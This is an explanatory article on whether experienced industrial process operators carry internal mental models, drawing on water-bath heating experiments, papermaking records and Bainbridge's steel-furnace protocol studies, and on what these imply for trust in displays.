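# Do experienced operators carry an internal model of the system they control, and should that change how far they trust its displays?

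## What an internal model is, and how one could show that operators have one

An internal model, or mental model, is knowledge of how a system behaves that a person can use to predict what it will do, including in situations new to them. Engineers and psychologists often attribute such models to operators, the people who monitor or control power stations, furnaces, aircraft and chemical plants through instruments and controls. *Interface design in the process industries*, a paper in NASA's archive of technical reports, starts by asserting that every operator runs the plant by his own mental model of the process. The usual view is that beginners lack this model and build it with practice.

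Whether operators have an internal model bears on how far they should trust their displays. An operator who can work out what the plant should be doing can compare a gauge reading with that expectation, and may notice that the reading cannot be right. One who has learned only which action goes with which reading cannot make that comparison and will respond to a false reading as smoothly as to a true one, even though the two operators might run the plant equally well on an ordinary day.

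### A beginner and an experienced operator at the same panel

Suppose an operator has to raise a tank of liquid from 60 to 70 °C, using a steam valve and a temperature dial. Heat takes several minutes to reach the thermometer. A beginner opens the valve, sees no change and opens it further. When the heat arrives, the reading climbs past 70 and keeps rising because more heat is already on its way. The beginner shuts the valve, waits too long to reopen it, and the temperature sinks below the target. An experienced operator opens the valve, turns it back to a new holding position while the dial still reads well under 70, and then leaves it alone. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reports that several studies of process operators found that experienced operators make the minimum number of actions and the output moves quickly and smoothly to its new level, while beginners make the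 output oscillate around that level.

The beginner uses feedback (closed-loop) control, acting on the error that the instruments show now. The experienced operator uses predictive (open-loop) control, choosing an action from its expected effect without waiting for the instruments to show an error. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrated a similar difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and start the same response before the blood temperature changes. Conant and Ashby argued that responding to error always leaves some variation in the result, whereas responding to the cause of a disturbance can in principle remove all of it.

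To predict what a system will do, an operator also needs an idea of its current state. The operator's mental picture is what they currently believe about the system's state and what it will do next, as distinct from their lasting knowledge of how it works. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator with a sound internal model can reason correctly from an out-of-date picture and still make a mistake.

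It is tempting to conclude from the smooth change to 70 °C that the experienced operator has an internal model. But he may simply remember that ten degrees more takes the valve at six for four minutes and then at four. That is predictive control too, and it takes no understanding of heat. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, criticised designers for supposing that operators reason consciously through even the simpler parts of their work. Rasmussen, who worked at the Danish nuclear research establishment at Risø, later sorted human performance into three levels:

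- Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a pilot makes small continuous movements of the stick to hold the wings level.
- In rule-based behaviour a familiar cue calls up a stored response: the low-level alarm sounds and the operator opens the make-up valve, as on many earlier occasions.
- Knowledge-based behaviour begins where no stored rule fits. The level is falling although more liquid is going in than coming out, so the operator considers a leak and a faulty gauge, and works out what each would do to the other readings.

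Rasmussen placed the explicit mental model at the knowledge-based level, but he thought the skill-based and rule-based levels also contain knowledge. In his view, rapid skilled movement depends on a dynamic model of the world that the person cannot describe, and stored rules reflect how the plant behaves because operators keep the rules that have worked.

### From Craik to the good regulator theorem

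The modern idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) divided prediction into three steps: a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the results back into an expectation about the world. Craik argued that machines could do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, used pulleys and levers to add together oscillations of various frequencies and so reproduce the height of the tide, although it looked nothing like the sea. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, and he proposed that the nervous system contains such models. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to a danger before it arrived. He presented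 this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

Control engineers gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. Several of their 1960s models of the human controller contained equations for the machine, which the simulated person ran faster than real time to choose an action. Rouse and Morris (1985) report in *On Looking into the Black Box* that, for tightly constrained tasks, engineers commonly assumed the person's model was perfect, because people must adapt to such a task to do it acceptably at all. The engineers could then derive the mental model by analysing the machine. For ships and process plants, which respond slowly and leave the operator free to decide when and how much to act, they assumed imperfect models. In both cases engineers assumed the model so that they could calculate performance, and nobody had observed it.

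Conant and Ashby wanted to show that model-making is necessary. Their theorem concerns three sets: S, the events that can occur in the system, each with a fixed probability; R, the regulator's possible actions; and Z, the possible outcomes. A function ψ assigns an outcome to every pair of action and event. The conditional probability p(R|S) describes how often the regulator takes each action when a given event occurs. The regulator succeeds by keeping the outcomes as constant as possible, measured by their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied.

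If a regulator sometimes responds to a state s with action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂, then its entropy H(Z) can be lowered by shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. So when a regulator has made H(Z) as small as possible, all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping one of those actions for each state and dropping the others leaves H(Z) unchanged and gives a mapping h: S → R. The simplest optimal regulator has this form, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

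In the tank example, suppose the incoming liquid can be cold, cool or warm, and that full, half and low steam respectively bring it to 70 °C. A person following a card with these three rules meets the theorem's conditions, but nobody can use the card to predict what happens when the pump stops. If half steam worked for all three inflows, the card would need only one line, and the "model" would contain no information about the inflow.

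The theorem has two further limits when applied to human operators. First, Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but set these aside as unnecessarily complex. Human operators may well be among the regulators they excluded. Second, the theorem assumes that the regulator can match its actions to the true state of the system. It doesn't cover a gauge that gives a wrong reading, which is the case that matters most for trust in displays.

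Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper, given what people ordinarily mean by making a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof does not establish its headline claim. They prove instead that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. This theorem covers thermostats as well as animals. However, the observer supplies the interpretation, another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent, and the model may be trivial. Neither theorem therefore lets us infer from an operator's good control that they understand the plant.

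### What would count as evidence

Rouse and Morris nevertheless cited the 1970 theorem in their opening paragraph to support the view that much human behaviour is hard to explain without mental models. But they doubted that researchers knew what they meant by the term. According to one earlier review, operators use mental models to estimate hidden variables, choose strategies, select actions, check results and understand surprises, which together cover everything an operator does. Rouse and Morris warned that the term, used this broadly, becomes another word for knowledge, and that research will end by finding that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

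Rouse and Morris define mental models by their function, as the mechanisms people use to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do. They admitted that this does not fully solve the problem, because the definition covers knowledge that a person merely retrieves as well as knowledge that a person calculates. The card on the panel could meet this definition. Requiring the knowledge to also yield predictions in new situations excludes the card, and that requirement is worth keeping even though many authors have not kept it. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, found that one author described mental models as deeply ingrained, while another described them as changing in the course of a conversation. They also found mental models described as images, facts or beliefs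 about causes.

Even once the term is defined, an internal model is hard to detect. Researchers can compare the performance of groups with different experience, but performance depends on perceiving the situation, reasoning about it and carrying out the response. They can also write a mathematical model of the operator and adjust its parameters until its errors are the same size as the operator's. But if the assumed mental model is imperfect, there are infinitely many imperfect models it could be, so a good match does not identify the one in the person's head. Rouse and Morris thought that researchers fairly often assumed it did.

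Researchers can also ask operators to think aloud during a task and transcribe what they say, which produces a verbal protocol. Rouse and Morris judged that protocols reveal what people are thinking about but little of how they think, and that putting a spatial image into words may distort it. Interviews have a further weakness. In a study by Rouse and Morris, what process operators said they would do differed from what they did. Rasmussen found that operators starting up thermal power stations rarely read out numbers and hardly mentioned planning. They seemed simply to know what was going on, and explained their reasoning only when something unfamiliar happened. He attributed this to "process feel", a subconscious dynamic model of the plant. That is a reasonable guess, but operators relying on a large stock of memorised responses would say just as little about their reasoning.

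Rouse and Morris also point out that experts may do better than beginners because they look at better evidence, not because they reason from it with a better model. Many studies overlook this possibility. For example, people control a system better when they have a predictor display, which shows where a computer expects the system to be in the near future. This may be because their own models of the system were faulty. Or it may be because they could not judge from an ordinary dial how fast a variable was accelerating, and would have predicted well enough had they known. Rouse and Morris cite some support for the second explanation, but it comes from a study that was not designed to decide between them. Experiments on whether people who have controlled a system by hand are better at monitoring its autopilot are ambiguous in the same way.

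### Three accounts of what practice leaves behind

The first account is Craik's, a model that the operator can run. There is good evidence for it in simple cases. Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, built on experiments in which people who understood how a simple device worked could infer how to operate it. His computer simulation predicted how long they would pause between control actions from the amount of inference each step required, and the measured pauses supported this prediction. Information about the device's own mechanism helped, but the general principles behind it did not matter. Experiments on teaching theory to process operators also bear on this result.

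This account has trouble with complex systems. Doyle and Ford report evidence that people can mentally simulate only the simplest models without error. They also report that many cognitive psychologists have inferred that people in complex environments rely on simplifying rules instead. Some have suggested that experts rely on abstract rules more than novices do, which would contradict the usual view of experience.

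On the second account, the operator has memorised which response goes with which situation. R. J. Beishon, a British researcher who studied paper-making and a continuous baking oven in the 1960s, proposed that operators keep permanent look-up tables of control information in memory. They recognise the state of the system, find the entry for it and act. A big enough table, with entries for combinations of readings and for trends, could produce very skilled control.

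The third account comes from *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), a study of people sharing out electricity among steel furnaces. Bainbridge found that an operator's knowledge of the process lies partly in the routines for doing the job, not only in a separate model that he consults. At the tank, a routine might be to check which batch is coming next, judge whether it will be colder, work out the extra steam and remember the answer until the batch arrives. The order of the steps reflects the facts that batches differ, that cold ones need more heat and that steam acts late. The results that the routines leave in memory make up the mental picture. An operator could have both the routines and the picture and still be unable to say how the tank would behave in general.

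The accounts make different predictions, though less different than one would like.

| | Familiar tasks | New faults | What people can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runnable model | Good control, with longer pauses where a decision takes more inference | Works out what the fault would do and what to try, as long as the system is simple enough to simulate | Why an action works, and what would happen if something changed, unless the model is spatial or subconscious |
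| Stored table | Fast, good control within the range of past experience | Applies the response to the most similar known situation, or has none | Which action goes with which situation, but not the reason |
| Routines without a separate model | Good control that anticipates coming events, as long as the remembered items are up to date | Copes if the fault changes only quantities that the routines already handle; goes wrong if it changes how the process works | The items checked and the conclusions reached, with little about the dynamics in general |

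Good control of a familiar process does not show whether an operator has an internal model. Bainbridge cites a 1967 finding that control with an explicit model and control without one may be mathematically equivalent, at least for simple tasks. Operators' explanations are also weak evidence, because people may be unable to describe a model they have, or may recite one from a manual without ever using it.

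New faults are the best test of whether operators have an internal model, but an imperfect one. Rasmussen and a colleague analysed 40 protocols from technicians who repaired electronic instruments. In normal workshop conditions, the technicians usually followed the signal from one measuring point to the next and judged each reading separately as good or bad. This required little more than a rough knowledge of typical circuits, and they did not usually reason from how the particular instrument worked. When taking measurements was unpleasant or risky, they instead reasoned carefully from the instrument's structure and function. So a technician can find an unfamiliar fault with a general search procedure, and whether people use rules or understanding may depend as much on working conditions as on the person. To favour a runnable model, an experiment would have to show that people can predict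 something specific about the system in a condition outside their practice, when others who see the same cues cannot.

### Understanding the process, the controller and the display

Studies of mental models usually cover what operators know about how heat, flow and pressure behave in the process. In most modern plants, an automatic controller runs the process and the operator monitors it for faults, so the operator also needs to understand the controller. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. If the tank starts losing heat through damaged insulation, the controller opens the steam valve a little further and the temperature stays at 70. The temperature dial is accurate, but it doesn't show the fault. An operator who knows what the controller does will check the valve position and notice the problem, perhaps hours before the valve reaches its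 limit and the temperature drops.

Knowing the process is different from knowing the chain from sensor to display. A layer of scale on the temperature probe can make it read 60 when the liquid is at 70. An operator who knows the process may doubt the reading, since this much steam should have produced more heat. But to find out whether it is wrong, the operator has to know where the probe sits, how it fails and which other instruments are independent of it. Operators do pick up some of this knowledge. Rasmussen noticed that they keep track of the plant using secondary signs such as the clicking of relays, which reach them by a different route from the dials. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators that led its researchers to widen their definition of a mental model. They had defined it as an understanding of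 how a system works, and they added how it fails and what workarounds are available.

Trust in a display may rest on any of these kinds of understanding. Trust is the belief that a display or automatic system will do its job, and reliance is acting on it. An operator may rely on a gauge without trusting it because there is nothing else to go by. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the display or automation is in the situation at hand. The best-known failure of calibration is automation bias, which means following automated advice, or missing a problem that the automation fails to flag, when other available evidence shows that the automation is wrong. Deep knowledge of the process does not rule this out. An operator who understands heating perfectly may still be reassured by two temperature displays that agree, not knowing that both get their signal from the same probe.

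## Heating a water bath: how practice changes the control of a slow system

In 1962 E. R. F. W. Crossman and J. E. Cooke published an experiment on the manual control of slow systems. Other researchers repeated and varied it over the next quarter of a century. Participants had to heat a beaker of water to a chosen temperature and then hold it steady (Jelsma and Bijlstra, *Process*, 1990). They could watch a thermometer and adjust the heating. The only difficulty was that the water took time to respond. According to Attwood's *The interaction between human and automatic control* (1969), it had a time constant of two minutes, meaning that two minutes after a change of setting the temperature had moved about 63% of the way to its new level. Attwood adds that people very easily made the temperature oscillate slowly.

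### Why a slow heater is hard to control

An imaginary heater with round numbers shows how this happens. The surroundings are at 20 °C. Each 1% of heater power adds 1 °C to the temperature at which the water eventually settles, so 40% power holds it at 60 °C and full power would take it to 120. The time constant is 10 minutes, and a change of power has no effect at all for the first 2 minutes. If someone switches the heater from off to full, the temperature after t minutes is

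T = 120 − 100 e^(−(t − 2)/10), for t greater than 2.

Suppose the target is 60. A beginner holds full power until the gauge reads 60, which takes about 7 minutes, and then cuts the power to zero. The water goes on receiving full heat for another 2 minutes and reaches about 71. If the beginner restores full power only when the gauge falls back to 60, the water cools to about 53 before the new heat arrives. Repeating this cycle keeps the temperature swinging between 53 and 71, peaking about every 7.5 minutes.

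A second person turns the power down to 40% when the gauge reads about 47, roughly 5 minutes after the start. The water keeps receiving full heat for two more minutes and reaches 60 just as the lower power takes effect, so it stays at that temperature. The beginner is using feedback control, while the second person is using predictive control. Waiting until the gauge reaches the target is too late, because the power has to be turned down while the reading is still 13 degrees below it.

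### What practice changed

In *A study of cognitive skills in complex systems*, Umbers (1976) reviewed Crossman and Cooke's experiment and the work that followed it. Crossman and Cooke found that participants used both feedback and open-loop control.

Goillau (1978), in *Developments in predictive displays for discrete and continuous tasks*, divides a beginner's response in tasks of this kind into a large first movement of the control, a period of "hunting" above and below the target, and a final phase of holding steady. Practice removes the hunting. Goillau also reports that an experienced person in Crossman and Cooke's task could adjust the heating accurately without seeing the temperature, so feedback cannot explain the accuracy. In a similar experiment with an air mixer, Kragt and Landeweerd (1974) watched participants go from overshooting and undershooting to a short routine: close the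 valve, wait, open it fully, wait again, and make one slight correction.

Attwood, who worked for the British paper company Bowaters, thought Crossman had overlooked the difference between a gradual response, which starts at once and takes a long time to finish, and a pure delay, during which nothing happens. So he built a version with both. Tap water ran through an electrically heated kettle and then along 18 feet of insulated copper pipe to a stirred vessel containing a thermometer. The pipe added a delay of just over two minutes to a time constant of about ten minutes, so the apparatus closely resembles the imaginary heater. Participants had to raise the temperature, for example from 40 to 55 °C. One participant, whom Attwood chose as typical of the good performers, made wild adjustments in the first trial and never got the water under control. In the second trial he got it under control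 after 70 minutes. In the third he overshot less, but the temperature still did not really settle.

Attwood then gave a new group the same task but let them adjust the heater only once every five minutes. Most of them brought the water temperature under control on the first trial. This suggests that practice partly teaches people to wait for each change to take effect before making another, and that an experimenter can produce much of the same benefit by imposing the wait. Making fewer adjustments is therefore poor evidence that a person has come to understand the system.

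Control improved even more when Attwood replaced the thermometer with a recorder that drew the temperature as a curve. The first trial with the recorder went far better than any trial without it, and people often had the water under control within half an hour. On the second trial, many moved the heater straight to the correct setting and waited. Attwood suspected that the length of the first session had helped them do this, since they often had another half hour to see that the setting they had found was right. The improvement on the first trial, before they had that experience, supports the warning by Rouse and Morris that good control may come from better evidence and have little to do with a better mental model.

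### The case for an internal model

Crossman and Cooke tried to predict their participants' behaviour with the mathematics of a linear feedback system, in which the response is proportional to quantities such as the error and its rate of change. This did not work well because people also took into account how the water had behaved earlier. Having participants think aloud did not help much either, since Umbers reports that it revealed little conscious decision making about control changes. Crossman and Cooke proposed instead to build a mechanism that could solve the same problem. If its performance matched a person's, they would accept it as a first approximation to what the person was doing.

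Cooke's later work, published in 1965, supplied most of the argument for what such a mechanism must contain. He again had people think aloud while heating the water, and this time all of them talked about control changes they planned to make. They spoke about the future far more than about the past. Cooke distinguished four kinds of prediction in what they said:

- continuing the present trend, as in expecting a rising temperature to go on rising
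- working out what a change of the control would do
- predicting their own later control changes
- saying what would happen under a setting or temperature that was only hypothetical

The first kind needs no knowledge of the heater. Cooke argued that an internal model best explained the other three, because a person who says what a different setting will do, and when, must know something about how the system behaves over time. He also found that people formed hypotheses to explain the water's behaviour. In his account, a person's internal model holds the relationships they have observed, their hypotheses explain those relationships, and they derive a plan of action from the hypotheses.

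Another of Cooke's experiments limited how often people could look at the temperature. Their control suffered only when the interval between looks was longer than a minute, and Cooke concluded that they must be predicting the temperature between looks. They probably were, but over a minute or less they could often do this well enough by assuming that the present trend would continue.

Cooke also tested a rival theory, in which a person sorts each relevant factor into a few states, such as "well below target" and "rising fast", and each combination of states triggers a particular action. He had participants draw up their own diagrams linking states to actions and use them as operating rules. They did not make decisions in the way the theory described, and the theory left out learning and prediction. But Cooke thought it fitted well-practised decisions better than those of people with little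 experience, and he conceded that a set of rules might describe practised performance quite well. This is awkward for the usual view of expertise, because his best evidence for an internal model came from people who were still learning how the bath worked.

Some of his other results fit the stored-table account, in which people remember settings. People controlled the water better when the heater control had a scale, because they could go back to settings that had worked. Participants of limited intelligence understood the goal but could not achieve it. They did not seem to realise that they had to find the right setting rather than make a change whenever the temperature was wrong. People need this understanding to stop the hunting, but it is limited, and a person can have it without being able to say how the temperature will move in the next five minutes.

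### A rule that leaves the same trace

Suppose that after ten trials with the imaginary heater, a participant turns the power down to 40% at 47 degrees every time and the water reaches 60. He may know that full heat will keep coming for two minutes after he switches, and judge how much it will warm the water. Or he may have tried switching at 50, 45 and 48, and remembered what worked best. The recorded temperature, the number of control actions and the share he makes before the gauge shows an error would be the same in both cases. Hiding the gauge would not distinguish the two either, because he could just as easily memorise "full power for five minutes, then 40%".

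To separate the two, the experimenter has to change something. If the target becomes 70, the correct action is to go to 50% at about 59. In general, the reading at which to turn the power down is

120 − 1.22 × (120 − target),

where 1.22 is e^(2/10) and allows for the two minutes of heat still to come. A person with a good internal model will get close to this on the first attempt, without knowing the formula. A person who has only the memorised rule will either end up at 60 again or have to start experimenting.

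Even this test is easier to pass than it looks. Someone might simply add ten to both numbers because the target is ten degrees higher, and so turn the power down to 50% at 57 degrees. The water will be at about 68 when the lower power takes effect and will drift up to 70 over the next several minutes. In a real experiment, it would look as if the person had a slightly inaccurate model. Changing the process itself is more revealing. If the beaker holds twice as much water and loses heat at the same rate, the time constant doubles to 20 minutes. Holding the water at 60 still takes 40% power, but the right temperature for switching to it rises from 47 to about 54. A person who sticks to the old rule will reach only 54 by the time the lower power takes effect, and will then wait more than half an hour for the water to get within a degree of the target. Someone who can work out in advance that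 more water means a later switch knows more than the rule.

### Several baths, and a plant with visible stages

Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak (1986), in *Acquisition of Process Control Skills*, repeated Crossman's study on a computer with a harder task. Participants controlled one to four simulated baths and had to manage water levels and flow rates as well as temperatures. As in Crossman's study, people made fewer control actions with experience, and more of their behaviour was open-loop.

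With four baths, no single temperature curve shows how well a person is doing, and Moray and colleagues call describing the results a major problem. One of their solutions was the transition matrix, a table of how often each action follows each other action. The entries will be much alike if a person acts at random, but someone who has learned that a bath soon needs more heat after more cold water is let in will tend to follow adding water with heating the same bath. Moray and colleagues found that the matrices changed with practice in ways that matched the functional relations between the parts of the system, which they took as a sign of growing understanding.

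The matrices are better evidence than a count of actions, because they show that people learned something about this particular system and did not just become more patient. But a person can learn that two actions belong together without knowing why. An operator who turns up the heat because he expects the cold water to lower the temperature produces the same matrix entry as one who always does the two things in that order. The matrices therefore fit an internal model and Bainbridge's account of routines equally well. Bainbridge based that account on what people said when thinking aloud as they controlled the power to steel furnaces, a task in which beginners also started with feedback control.

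A 1975 study by Brigham and Laios came closer to separating rules from understanding. The experimenters used a laboratory process plant, which Umbers describes as "leaky cans", and varied what people could see and what they had been told. People who could watch the intermediate stages of the process as well as its final output controlled it better. Instructions about the plant's structure and dynamics also helped, but the effect was not statistically significant. People who had both did best and outperformed an automatic controller. A chart recorder made practically no difference, unlike the one in Attwood's experiment.

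Brigham and Laios concluded that people develop an anticipatory model of the plant, which lets them use information about what is happening inside it. The comparison with the automatic controller was uneven, because the controller worked only from the plant's input and output. Seeing the intermediate stages may also have helped people for a simpler reason. When material passes from one stage to the next, a person watching an early stage can see what will soon reach the end and respond in advance. That takes some knowledge of how the stages connect, but much less prediction than the heater requires. The participants could not say in any detail how they used the information.

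### What happened when conditions changed

Brigham and Laios had another group watch the automatic controller run the plant before taking over. These people performed almost as well as those who had received both the instructions and the view of the intermediate stages, as long as they kept to the controller's course. When they departed from it, their control deteriorated. Of these experiments' results, this one most resembles the change of target from 60 to 70. The group was hard to tell from people who understood the plant until they left the familiar course, where they had little to guide them. The result has a weakness as a test, because people left the course through their own actions rather than when the experimenters chose, and those who left it may have been poorer controllers to begin with.

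Crossman and Cooke also moved people between an easy and a difficult version of the water bath. Skill transferred quite well from the difficult version to the easy one. On some trials, people who had started with the easy version did better than people who had practised only the difficult one. If the two versions called for different settings, a list of settings would have been of little use, so participants must have carried over something more general. This could have been an idea of how heated water behaves or, equally, the habit of making one change, waiting and correcting, which suits almost any slow system. Crossman had observed in 1960 that operators could not move from one industrial process to another without relearning the job. This does not show whether they had an internal model, since a detailed model of one plant would be no more use in another than a table of its settings.

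Crossman and Cooke gave one group a scientific explanation of the apparatus, and this group did markedly worse than people who had been told nothing. Umbers suggests that the explanation may have covered the wrong things. The hard part of the water bath is how it responds over time, and Attwood found that papermakers did improve after he explained time lags to them and showed them his kettle.

Umbers concluded from the studies he reviewed that control skill depends on an internal model built up through experience. The studies establish that practice leads people to act on what they expect, but it is much less certain whether they draw those expectations from a model or from memory. In the one group that clearly left familiar conditions, good control rested on something narrower than an understanding of the plant.

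### From hours of practice to years

In these experiments, "experienced" usually means that a person has done the task several times. Moray (1980), in *Human information processing and supervisory control*, notes that psychologists' experiments typically involve no more than two or three variables, last a few hours at most and minimize the effects of practice. Experimenters may even reject a participant who invents a more efficient way of doing the task. The groups are also small, which is a problem because people differ so much at this task. In a 1966 water-bath experiment by Beishon, differences between individuals affected performance much more than the conditions he was comparing. Each of Attwood's published charts shows one person he picked as typical.

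Attwood's papermakers had years of practice but do not seem to have formed a sound model of the system they controlled. They kept the weight of the paper on target by adjusting a valve, the stuffgate, which controls the flow of pulp. The weight typically started to change about three minutes after an adjustment, then changed gradually, with a time constant of about 20 minutes. The papermakers all knew by heart how far to move the valve for a given change of weight, though their figures differed. They also all knew there was a delay, but none knew its real nature. They would often take a sample three or four minutes after a correct adjustment, find only half the change they wanted, and adjust again.

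In one case Attwood recorded, a machineman closed the valve considerably to make lighter paper, just after the shift change at ten in the evening. He then corrected it after almost every sample, and both the valve and the weight swung up and down until about four in the morning. The valve finished exactly where he had first put it. His first move was good predictive control from memory, but he lacked an accurate expectation of how the weight would approach its new level, so he treated a perfectly good reading as a sign that he had made a mistake.

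Other operators did better. At the conference where he presented the paper, Attwood said he would rather leave a change of weight to an operator than to a simple automatic controller. N. K. Bridge, an audience member, described an operator who made very few changes to the valve until he saw a computer run it by feedback. After that, he made more and larger changes whenever he had control.

Another listener discussed the machineman on the earlier shift, who had left the valve alone for three hours although his samples were consistently a little heavy. The listener thought the man had learned how unreliable the readings were and knew that acting on them would make things worse. The chairman called this a very good interpretation but said there were others. The man may have understood the delay, or he may have been content with slightly heavy paper, as machinemen at another mill were. One cannot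 tell from a record of his actions whether he distrusted the readings or did not mind that they were slightly heavy.

Bainbridge (1983) warned that skilled operators may also lose their skill after a long period of monitoring an automatic system. When they take over, they may make the process oscillate, and they have to wait for feedback instead of predicting the result as they once did. They then find it hard to tell whether the readings mean something is wrong with the system.

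## Sharing power among five steel furnaces: what experienced operators say they are thinking

In the water-bath experiments, people had one temperature to control. In the late 1960s, Bainbridge studied a job in which the operator had to keep track of five furnaces at once and seldom needed to touch the controls. Experienced operators and university students ran a simulated steelworks melting shop, deciding how much power each electric furnace received. Another person controlled each furnace's cycle of steel-making stages, which lasted about five hours, and the furnaces were usually at different stages. Together the furnaces could use only a fixed amount of electricity in each half-hour. At the real works, the electricity board imposed severe penalties for going over the limit, but leaving power unused meant making less steel.

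Measures of how people controlled the power showed little difference between the operators and the students. People averaged only 9 or 10 control actions an hour, so comparing their actions with the displays revealed little about how they made their choices. Bainbridge therefore asked them to think aloud, and the transcripts showed differences between beginners and experienced operators.

### Why a high reading may need no action

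Two displays showed how the present rate of power use compared with the limit. An operator who held them at a given value would finish the half-hour with exactly the right total. But some stages of steelmaking take a great deal of power, others take between a sixth and a third as much, and some take none, so a high reading may fall without the operator doing anything.

In an invented example, the furnaces have a limit of 50 units for a half-hour. After 10 minutes they have used 20 units and are using 2 a minute, which would bring the total to 60. A beginner sees the excess and halves the supply to a furnace that was taking 0.8 units a minute. Five minutes later another furnace, also taking 0.8, finishes its stage and needs no more power. The projected total is now too low, so the beginner restores the first furnace to full power, and the half-hour ends at 46 units. An experienced operator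 knows at minute 10 that the other furnace is about to finish, so he changes nothing and ends at 48.

The two totals are almost the same, although the beginner disturbed a furnace unnecessarily. This may partly explain why the two groups looked so similar. Counting control actions should separate them better, but with only 9 or 10 actions an hour, establishing a difference would take many hours of work.

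Umbers had a similar difficulty with experienced controllers of a regional gas grid. When he had them run a simulation of their own job, they differed only slightly on several measures of performance. But their transcripts from the real control room showed that they predicted in different ways, and some seemed to predict more accurately than others.

### Two routines and a mental picture

Bainbridge divided the transcripts into short phrases and classified each by its content, such as the present rate of power use, the stage of a furnace or a prediction about it. She then drew flow diagrams of the recurring sequences. About a dozen small routines accounted for most of the phrases, and they served two main activities.

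When power use was within acceptable limits, the operator reviewed the furnaces, noting each one's current stage and the next. If the next stage would greatly change power use, he predicted the new total. If he did not like that total, he chose an action to take when the stage changed. After reviewing all the furnaces, he chatted with the experimenter. He must have been watching the power as he talked, because he went back to work as soon as it changed significantly.

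When power use was outside the limits, the operator first checked whether a coming stage change would fix this. If the change would cause a new problem instead, he might work out what to do about that too. If no coming change would help, he used priority rules to choose a furnace. The choice mattered because cutting the power spoils the steel in some stages but does no harm in others.

The operator checked the power at the end of each step. If it was unchanged, he continued, and otherwise he switched to whichever activity now applied. He gathered the most important facts about all five furnaces before the details, rather than investigating each furnace fully in turn, so he still had an overview if he had to break off early. After interruptions unrelated to the task, such as a question about how much sugar he took in his tea, he resumed where he had left off.

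Bainbridge drew each routine with a box at its head to hold the result. One box might contain "furnace C finishes at 10:20" and another "then cut furnace A to 75%". The operator uses the result in a box if he considers it reliable, and goes through the routine if the box is empty or the result is doubtful. Bainbridge called the contents of the boxes the operator's mental picture of the process. They also determine what he does next, since an operator who already knows the next stage change can go straight to choosing an action. Operators often used these remembered results even when they could have read the values from the panel.

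Some evidence for such a picture comes from studies that did not depend on thinking aloud. *Processes underlying human performance* (Bainbridge, 1998) describes a 1970 experiment in which the French researcher Bisseret asked air traffic controllers, after an hour's work, what they remembered about their aircraft. Those with several years' experience recalled 33 items on average, more than those with less experience. They most often remembered an aircraft's height, then its position, then the time it would reach its next fix point, which was also the order in which they compared these items when looking for possible collisions. Many of their errors placed an aircraft too far ahead. In another study, controllers remembered most about aircraft for which they had chosen an action but not yet carried it out. These findings suggest that controllers kept in mind the outcome of their own work on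 the traffic, including their expectations, rather than a copy of the display.

### What experience changed

At first, the beginners used only feedback control and knew few of the available strategies. They learned slowly to take future events into account. They also went through the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas the experienced operators grouped those in the same stage. Grouping presumably saved effort, because an operator has to answer similar questions about how much power furnaces in the same stage need and when that will change.

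Beginners had trouble using information from one routine in another. A student might note during a review that a furnace was about to finish, but not use this a few minutes later when deciding whether to cut the power. The more sophisticated of the experienced operators could calculate in kilowatt-hours what a coming stage change or a control action would do to the total.

Umbers also recorded newcomers learning a simplified version of the gas task, and they too made more predictions as they practised. However, giving such newcomers extra predictive information did not improve their control, even after twice as many trials. This information seems to be of little use to people who have not yet learned how it fits into their decisions.

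How much operators predict also depends on the job. Predicting and deciding made up 88% of controllers' goal-directed activity in the gas control room, but 32% among electricity grid controllers. Counting predictions is therefore a poor way to measure expertise unless everyone is doing the same task.

### Experienced operators with an out-of-date picture

Some experienced operators performed poorly because they did not keep their predictions up to date. Suppose an operator decides at 10:05 that he will have to cut furnace A's power when furnace B starts a heavy stage at 10:20. At 10:12 furnace D finishes, so the cut is no longer necessary. If he does not update his prediction, he may still cut furnace A's power at 10:20. An action like this looks senseless in a record of the controls, and Bainbridge points out that only the transcript can explain it.

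Dealing with the most urgent thing first was efficient, but it could cause the same trouble. When power use changed sharply, operators immediately considered what action to take and looked for the cause later, if at all, so they could choose an action while their idea of the next stage change was already wrong. Other people could refine their choice of action in increasing detail but found it hard to commit to it. This difficulty was unrelated to how well they could think about the task.

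Bainbridge's results show a risk in relying on a mental picture of the system. Operators who work from remembered results look at the panel less, and if their picture is out of date, they can be wrong even though the display is right. Her experiment did not test the opposite case, whether operators could use their picture to recognise a false reading. Bainbridge later added that a picture can become so consistent that people notice only what agrees with it.

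### Equations, tables and a baking oven

Most mathematical models of human control at the time described someone who sees an error in a single quantity and decides how far to move a control. In the furnace task, this decision was a small part of the work. The models leave out which furnace the operator checks next, what he remembers about it and when he checks it again. They also leave out the knowledge that Bainbridge found in the routines themselves.

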